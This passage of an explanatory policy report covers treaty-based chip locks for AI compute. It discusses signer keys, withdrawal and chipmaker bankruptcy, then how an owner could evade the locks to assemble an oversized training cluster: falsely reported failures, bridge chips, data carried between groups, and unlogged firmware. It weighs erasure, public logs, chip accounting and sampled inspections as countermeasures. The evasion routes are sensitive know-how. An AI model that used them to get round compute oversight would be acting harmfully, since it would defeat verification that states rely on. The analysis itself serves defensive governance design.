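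Individual appeals would not reveal that a signer was quietly delaying one country's requests. The treaty body could publish how long each signer takes to answer and how often it refuses, broken down by country. If requests from one bloc took five days and similar requests from the other took one day, the first bloc would have evidence for a complaint.

### A lost or stolen key

If a signer loses its key, the other two can still approve changes together, but either of them can then block a change. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of the keys in several places, since chips could become permanently unusable if somebody destroyed every copy.

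Theft is more dangerous, because the victim may not notice it. If two signatures are required, a thief with one key still needs another signer's help or a second stolen key. Petrie also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips. If one million chips were divided into 20 equal batches, the theft of one batch's keys would endanger only 50,000 chips. This helps only if the keys for different batches are kept in separate places.

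DigiNotar, a Dutch company that signed certificates for websites, shows the risk of relying on a single issuer. In 2011 an intruder used its systems to create more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google. Browser makers stopped trusting the company, the Dutch government took over its operations, and it went bankrupt within weeks. Government websites that relied on it needed new certificates quickly. If a sole issuer of re-pairing permissions lost control of its key, states would have to choose between accepting possible forgeries and letting every lease run out.

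Replacing a stolen key requires chips that can accept a new one. Manufacturers could build the signers' long-term public keys into the circuits, and the signers would use the matching private keys only at ceremonies. The everyday working keys would then be easy to replace. Each signer should also keep a second long-term key in another vault, so that it can replace a lost key with the agreement of one other signer. Otherwise, two signers might have to replace the third signer's key by themselves, and they could use the same power to expel that signer.

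### When a state leaves

If a state left the treaty, its signer would leave too. The two remaining signers could still grant permission, but each would have a veto until the treaty's members agreed on a third. The treaty should therefore name a reserve signer in advance, and the chips should already hold its public key.

It is harder to decide what should happen to the leaving state's own chips. If they stopped working as soon as it left, few states would join. If they unlocked, a state could join to obtain chips, then leave and build an oversized cluster. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the groups locked permanently but continue to renew leases and approve repairs, as long as the state allows inspections. The state would be free to build new chips without locks. Aarne and Petrie expect states with their own chip industry to leave such an agreement gradually this way, which would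 give the others time to react.

Even under that compromise, the leaving state would depend on its former partners for signatures. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal, and a similar period would give the two sides time to negotiate inspections. During that time, leases and repairs should continue as normal, or the other states could withhold them to punish the state for leaving lawfully.

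### When a chipmaker goes bankrupt

If a chipmaker had no vote, its bankruptcy could not block permissions, but its chips would still depend on it for identity records, firmware updates and spare parts. The identity records are the easiest to protect. If the treaty parties already hold the table of every chip's public key, they can keep checking chips being added to the group without the company.

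Firmware is harder, because somebody has to fix security flaws for as long as the chips are in use. The treaty should require chipmakers to deposit their source code and technical documents with the treaty body. It should also require the signers' approval for any firmware that affects the lock. Otherwise, if a chipmaker went bankrupt, whoever bought its signing key could rewrite the lock on every chip it had sold. National laws would have to keep that key out of the bankruptcy sale.

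Spare chips may run out even if all the keys are safe. A locked group could accept a different model of chip only if the two models could work together and used the same lock, which is unlikely for chips from different manufacturers. Owners of chips from a small company should probably keep more spares than the failure rate alone would justify. ICANN had a related problem in 2023, when the supplier of its security modules left the business soon after ICANN generated a new root key on them. ICANN had to choose another supplier and generate a different key the following year.

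## How could re-pairing be abused to build an oversized cluster, and what would stop it?

Even signers who are honest and always available see only part of what happens inside a data centre, so an owner could try to use the permissions they grant to build an oversized cluster. Most ways to do this are failures of accounting: a chip listed as dead may still work, a chip may count towards two groups, or a chip may carry data from one group to the next. There are no real cases to study, so the evidence comes from arithmetic, research on training over slow links, and experience with website certificates and nuclear inspections.

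A few strict rules stop almost all of these abuses as long as every chip's lock works. The rules fail if an owner can break locks, and some abuses need very few broken chips. For example, about ten could be enough to join ten groups of 1,024 chips into one cluster. A public log, a count of every chip and random inspections would make such an owner easier to catch.

### False claims of failure

The simplest abuse is to report a working chip as dead, install the replacement and keep both. At an annual failure rate of 9 percent, a 1,024-chip group receives 92 replacements a year. If nobody retired the removed chips, the group could have 1,116 working chips after one year and nearly 1,500 after five.

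Retirement stops this growth, because the remaining chips change their keys and the removed chip's lease runs out. Chips removed at different times can't form a group of their own either, because their lists don't match.

The owner still gains working chips that nobody expects to see again. An owner of one million chips would report about 90,000 failures a year. If 5 percent of those reports were false, the owner would keep 4,500 working chips a year. While their locks hold, these chips can only compute alone. But the owner could try to break the locks in private, and it would hardly matter if most attempts destroyed the chip. The issuer therefore needs to collect chips reported as failed, as well as end their membership.

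### One chip in two groups

If a chip could belong to two groups, an owner could chain groups together without limit. Ten groups of 1,024 chips, with one shared chip at each join, would make a cluster of 10,231 chips. A hundred groups would make a cluster of more than 102,000, about as large as those used for some frontier models.

A shared chip could pass data quickly enough for ordinary training. *Pier* (2025) gives the bandwidth of fourth-generation NVLink as 900 gigabytes per second. Even if only half of that is available in each direction, the 200-gigabyte gradient of a model with 100 billion parameters would cross a join in less than half a second.

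The issuer's register should reveal any chip that is listed twice. Even if a duplicate goes unnoticed, a chip that hasn't been tampered with will reject the second list, because each chip can belong to only one group.

A chip with a broken lock could ignore that rule. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a small number of compromised devices could secretly pass averaged gradients between supposedly separate clusters. Cheating could then be much cheaper than under a mechanism that forces the owner to break every chip. The owner could wire together one broken chip from each group, and the register would show nothing unusual. Anyone who physically extracted a chip's device identity key could also make another machine impersonate that chip.

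However, a bridge needs a cable, which inspectors can look for. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests in-person audits, surveillance cameras and cable inspections to check that separate groups stay separate. Locked groups need only slow links to each other, so a fast cable between two of them would be hard to explain.

### Old permissions

An owner might save every permission and try to reuse one, for example to bring back a chip that had left. Membership versions prevent this, as long as each chip keeps its version in permanent storage that the owner can't reset.

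Old firmware creates a similar risk, because a version with a known security flaw may still carry the manufacturer's valid signature. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne describe an existing defence called rollback protection. The device compares the firmware's version number with a number in its secure memory and refuses to run versions that are too old. If an attacker can reset that memory, both protections fail.

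### Carrying data between groups

Even if every membership rule is followed, a re-paired chip can help an oversized cluster by carrying data from one group to the next. Suppose a chip with 192 gigabytes of memory changes groups every hour and keeps its memory contents. Nobody has to touch the chip, because only its list of partners changes. On average it carries 192 gigabytes ÷ 3,600 seconds, or about 53 megabytes per second, which is more than 400 times the capacity of a 1-megabit-per-second link.

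Low-communication training could use this traffic. The best-known method is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication). Each group trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then sends only the difference between its old and new parameters. The system averages these differences and uses the result to update every copy. According to *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025), DiLoCo and its variants have needed up to 500 times less communication than conventional training, though few studies have tested how well the resulting models perform on practical tasks.

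In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) spread the traffic more evenly by dividing the model into 24 fragments and exchanging one at every step. They also simulated the bandwidth needed to train a 5-billion-parameter model at two sites. The table uses their figures for one-second steps and chips that spend 90 percent of the time computing.

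| Traffic | Megabytes per second |
|---|---|
| NVLink inside a group | 900,000 |
| Conventional training between two sites | 13,000 |
| Slow link at the proposed limit of 1 gigabyte per second | 1,000 |
| Low-communication training, 16 bits per parameter | 210 |
| Low-communication training, 4 bits per parameter | 54 |
| **One chip that changes groups every hour** | **53** |
| One chip that changes groups every day | 2.2 |
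| One chip that changes groups every week | 0.3 |
| Slow link at 1 megabit per second | 0.13 |

The figures of 54 and 53 are only averages. Douillard and colleagues send a little data at every step, whereas the chip would deliver everything once an hour. With one-second steps, the groups would train alone for 3,600 steps between exchanges, which could damage the model. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested longer gaps between exchanges, using eight copies of a model and links of 100 megabits per second. When the copies exchanged results every 1,000 steps instead of every 100, the chips spent 85 percent of their time computing, up from 36 percent. But perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from about 19 to 28.

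Large models often take longer per step, which makes hourly exchanges more practical. At ten seconds per step, only 360 steps pass between exchanges. A chip with 192 gigabytes of memory could also carry the update for a model with 384 billion parameters, at 4 bits per parameter. Douillard and colleagues found that compression to 4 bits raised a small model's error by only 0.09 percent, while compression to 2 bits raised it by 32 percent.

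An owner could also move several chips at once. Google DeepMind (2026) reported training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Five to twelve chips that changed groups every hour could carry data at the same average rate.

In a fixed group, the issuer would quickly notice this kind of abuse. A 1,024-chip group normally needs a replacement about every four days, so a request every hour would stand out. The danger is much greater in a pool approved in advance, where chips regroup without a signature.

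A pool of 8,192 chips could be split into eight working groups of 1,024, each with eight copies of the model on 128 chips per copy. After an hour of separate training, the scheduler could form eight new groups, each with one copy from every old group. The new groups would average their copies over fast links, leaving all 8,192 chips with the same model. The pool would then have trained as one cluster, even though no group ever exceeded 1,024 chips.

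### Memory erasure and a minimum interval

The best safeguard is for a chip to erase its memory whenever it leaves a group. The protected part of the chip would have to do the erasing, because the owner controls the ordinary software. Petrie and Aarne put the H100's memory bandwidth at about 3 terabytes per second, so overwriting 192 gigabytes at that speed would take less than a tenth of a second. Chips that stay in a group during a repair could keep their data.

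A minimum interval between membership changes limits how fast a chip can carry data from one group to another if some data survives erasure. If a chip kept its full memory, it would have to stay in each group for almost 18 days to hold the average rate to 1 megabit per second, which no cloud provider could accept. If erasure missed 0.1 percent of the memory, 26 minutes would be enough. A short interval is therefore sufficient only if erasure removes almost all of the data.

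These rules make little difference if the lock already allows 1 gigabyte per second between groups. Re-pairing every hour would add only about 5 percent to what a chip could send over that link, and low-communication training would already fit within the limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* therefore recommends fixed sets only alongside mechanisms that track or limit the total computation used over time.

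Data can also leave through the server's main processor. O'Gara and colleagues point out that chips could use this route to exchange data without NVLink, though more slowly, and suggest adding delay to the connection as a deterrent. Limiting it to 1 megabit per second would cause trouble for honest owners, because saving a checkpoint three times the size of a 100-billion-parameter model would take about 55 days. Each group would probably need its own fast storage, encrypted with keys that only its members hold. Nobody appears to have published a design for this.

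### Spares secretly put to work

An owner might also train on spare chips while claiming they are idle. Even chips used part-time can speed up training. In one experiment by Douillard and colleagues, a run temporarily grew from four sets of chips to 16 and finished in 62 percent of the usual time.

If spares don't count towards the size limit, a 1,024-chip group with 17 spares could secretly run 1,041 chips, a gain of less than 2 percent. A 64-chip group with four spares would gain 6 percent. The gain would be larger if the owner could persuade the issuer to approve hundreds of spares. Counting every spare towards the limit is simpler and removes the problem.

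Intact spare parts in a warehouse belong to no group, so the issuer mainly needs to know that they are still there.

### A dishonest issuer and a public log

With quorum signatures, one dishonest signer can't approve a change alone. But two working together could accept false claims of failure, overlook missing chips or admit a chip whose lock they knew to be broken. They still couldn't make intact chips accept a membership list longer than the maximum set in their circuits, or join two groups at once. Firmware is a bigger danger, because if the signers and the chipmaker together approved a version without the lock, the owner could build an oversized cluster without breaking any chip's lock.

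A public log would make secret approvals much harder. The model is Certificate Transparency, a system that Google engineers designed after the DigiNotar break-in. Companies that issue website certificates submit them to public logs, and major browsers reject certificates that lack evidence of logging. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested. False certificates can still be issued, but they are hard to use without leaving a public record.

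The logs are append-only, so their operators can add entries but can't change or delete old ones without detection. The operator computes a fingerprint of each entry, combines the fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs until only one is left. Any change to an old entry changes this top fingerprint. To prove that an entry is in a log of one million, the operator needs to supply only about 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes. It would take about 11 years for one million locked chips to need one million replacements.

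Each chip in a locked group could require proof that a permission is in the log before accepting it, which would make unlogged permissions useless. Website certificates often carry only a log operator's promise to add them soon, because websites need them right away. A locked group with spares can wait a day for the actual entry.

Dishonest signers might keep two logs, showing one to the public and the other to the chips. Each chip could store the latest top fingerprint it has accepted, and inspectors could read it from a few chips and compare it with the public log's history. A fingerprint missing from that history would mean somebody has kept a second log. The public log should also list every approved firmware version, so that outside experts could examine any change to the lock.

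### A balance of all chips

The log can show that the issuer approved a replacement, but not that the old chip was dead. To confirm that, a treaty body needs to account for every chip. Ansari compares a chip registry to nuclear material accountancy, in which inspectors start with the recorded stock, add what arrives, subtract what leaves and compare the result with what they find.

The table gives an invented balance for a treaty that covers 1.1 million locked chips.

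| Status | Chips |
|---|---|
| Active in a group | 993,000 |
| Spare in a group | 7,000 |
| In storage, in transit or under repair | 10,000 |
| Retired and awaiting collection | 7,500 |
| Retired and destroyed | 82,000 |
| Total accounted for | 1,099,500 |
| Total made | 1,100,000 |
| **Missing** | **500** |

Lease renewals could check most of this balance automatically. If every active chip and spare had to sign its group's daily renewal request, the issuer would get new evidence each day for one million of the chips. Inspectors could then concentrate on the other 100,000, which can't always sign.

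Chips are easier to count than nuclear material because they come in whole units. In 2003 Japan reported that its Tokai reprocessing plant was short 206 kilograms of plutonium, about 3 percent of what the plant had separated since 1977. Officials later attributed most of the gap to waste, radioactive decay and earlier overestimates. Chips don't decay or dissolve into waste, so a gap between the records and the count means that the records are wrong or a chip is missing.

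Accounting for locked chips also requires an accurate total of how many were made. Ansari reports that fewer than two dozen facilities produced chips below the 14-nanometre class in 2023, so treaty staff could plausibly count production at the factory. But Aarne and Petrie point out that states would first have to agree which chips count as relevant to AI, whether to exempt consumer GPUs, and how to treat clusters of chips without the hardware controls. If exempt chips can lawfully be used to build a large cluster, an owner could build one even when every locked chip is accounted for.

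### Random checks of returned parts

Inspectors can check a random sample of the chips that an owner reports as dead instead of examining every one. If a share p of the claims is false, the chance that n random checks find at least one false claim is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 5 percent false claims, 59 checks give 1 − 0.95^59, or just over 95 percent. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of claims, as long as that total is large. The table applies this to an owner of one million chips who reports 90,000 failures a year.

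| False claims | Chips kept per year | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 29 |
| 5% | 4,500 | 59 |
| 1% | 900 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90 | 2,995 |

Random checks are therefore good at catching an owner who wants thousands of extra chips, but weak against one who needs only a few for a bridge. The inspectors should choose which claims to check after the owner has made them, and ask for the parts immediately. Otherwise the owner could avoid cheating on the claims that would be checked and cheat on the rest.

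Inspectors would need many more checks if they counted every returned chip that works as a false claim, because some faults come and go and operators often remove healthy chips along with a broken one. If a tenth of honest returns worked on the test bench, 59 checks would find about six working chips from an honest owner. An owner who also lied about 5 percent of failures would average between eight and nine, a difference that could easily be chance. Inspectors would need about 570 checks to tell the two owners apart reliably.

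A better test is whether the owner returned the right chip. A working chip can't join a hidden cluster while inspectors hold it. To cheat, the owner has to keep the working chip and either return nothing or substitute a dead chip.

The inspectors should destroy or permanently mark every returned part so that an owner can't use the same dead chip to support several claims. They still need a reliable way to identify a dead chip. Ansari mentions physical unclonable functions, which use tiny manufacturing differences as a fingerprint, but notes that their security and feasibility need more research. Many of these functions also work only on a chip that still responds to electrical signals.

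### Honest discrepancies and false alarms

Even honest owners would cause discrepancies. A technician may scan the wrong label, a crate may arrive late, or a fire may destroy chips before anyone can record them. If one record in a thousand were wrong, a register of one million chips would contain about 1,000 errors. Cutting off a group for each error would do more damage than most cheating. The issuer should first ask the owner for an explanation, then query the chips for their identities, and send an inspector only if the discrepancy remains.

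Unusual failure rates are weaker evidence than missing parts. A 1,024-chip group that averages 92 failures a year would have more than 120 about one year in 400. Among 977 such groups, two or three with honest owners would exceed 120 every year by chance. Failure rates in real clusters vary far more than this, as Meta's two research clusters showed, so a bad batch of chips could look like fraud. A high failure rate is a good reason to check more returned parts, but it shouldn't be enough to accuse an owner.

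How many checks are enough is partly a political decision. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the US wanted seven. Both numbers were judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not the results of a technical calculation. The 5 percent and 95 percent in the sampling example are choices of the same kind.

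### What the records reveal

A log that helps catch cheating also reveals information about honest owners. Daley warns in the national-security publication War on the Rocks that chip availability and outage patterns may reveal how reliable and how large a country's computing base is. If a rival saw that a secret site replaced 25 chips in ten days, it could divide by the usual failure rate and estimate that the site had about 10,000 chips.

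The log could publish a fingerprint of each permission and keep the details private. But the details are predictable enough that anyone could compute the fingerprints of all likely replacements and look for a match. Each entry would therefore need a secret random number, which the issuer would reveal only to the owner and to auditors. The issuer could also publish the same number of entries every day, adding dummy ones on quiet days to hide how many were real.

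With this secrecy, the public could no longer check whether any chip appears in two groups. Auditors from both blocs would have to do that using the full records. Daley argues that the inspected side should be able to verify what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed, but calls it "conjecture" whether AI monitoring can achieve this against a state.

Old records also reveal more as analysis improves. Petrie and Aarne see this as a deterrent, since an owner who cheats today risks discovery when inspectors re-examine old logs with better software. Daley argues that a state must also consider what a rival's future AI systems could learn about its secrets from the same data. Deleting detailed records after a few years would reduce that risk, but it would also help an owner whose cheating had not been detected by then.

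### How much depends on tamper resistance

The safeguards differ greatly in how many broken locks they tolerate. The table estimates how many chips an owner would have to break to make about 10,000 locked chips work as one cluster.

| Method | Chips with broken locks | Most useful clue |
|---|---|---|
| Keep chips reported as dead | About 10,000 | Missing or substituted parts |
| Bridge ten groups of 1,024 | About ten | Fast cables between groups |
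| Carry data between ten groups | About ten that skip erasure | Very frequent changes of group |
| Return to old membership lists | Most of the chips in each group, with little gain in size | Mismatched versions at lease renewal |
| Install approved firmware without the lock | None | The firmware entry in the public log |

Accounting works well against false failure claims even if an owner can break locks, because the owner needs thousands of chips and each one leaves a gap in the balance. But stopping a bridge depends mainly on tamper resistance, because a few broken chips are hard to find by inspection. Inspectors would have to examine about 2,650 of 10,240 chips, or a quarter of them, to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of ten broken ones.

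Researchers disagree about how strong the chips' protection must be. Ansari argues for tamper evidence, meaning that an attack leaves signs inspectors can find later, as with seals on nuclear equipment. Petrie and Aarne consider this sufficient for verifying what chips did in the past, but for promises about future use they want an enclosure that permanently disables the chip before the attacker can get around its rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes such a response, in which the chip wipes its private key and can also destroy many microscopic fuses so that it never works again.

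A lock on group membership is meant to limit future use, so Petrie and Aarne's standard seems right. Tamper evidence would deter an owner who fears being caught, but it wouldn't stop a state that had decided to leave the treaty and no longer cared about being caught. Ansari cites an estimate that high physical security for such enclosures could take several years to achieve. Until then, regularly inspecting the cables between groups may be a better defence against bridges than relying on the chips themselves.
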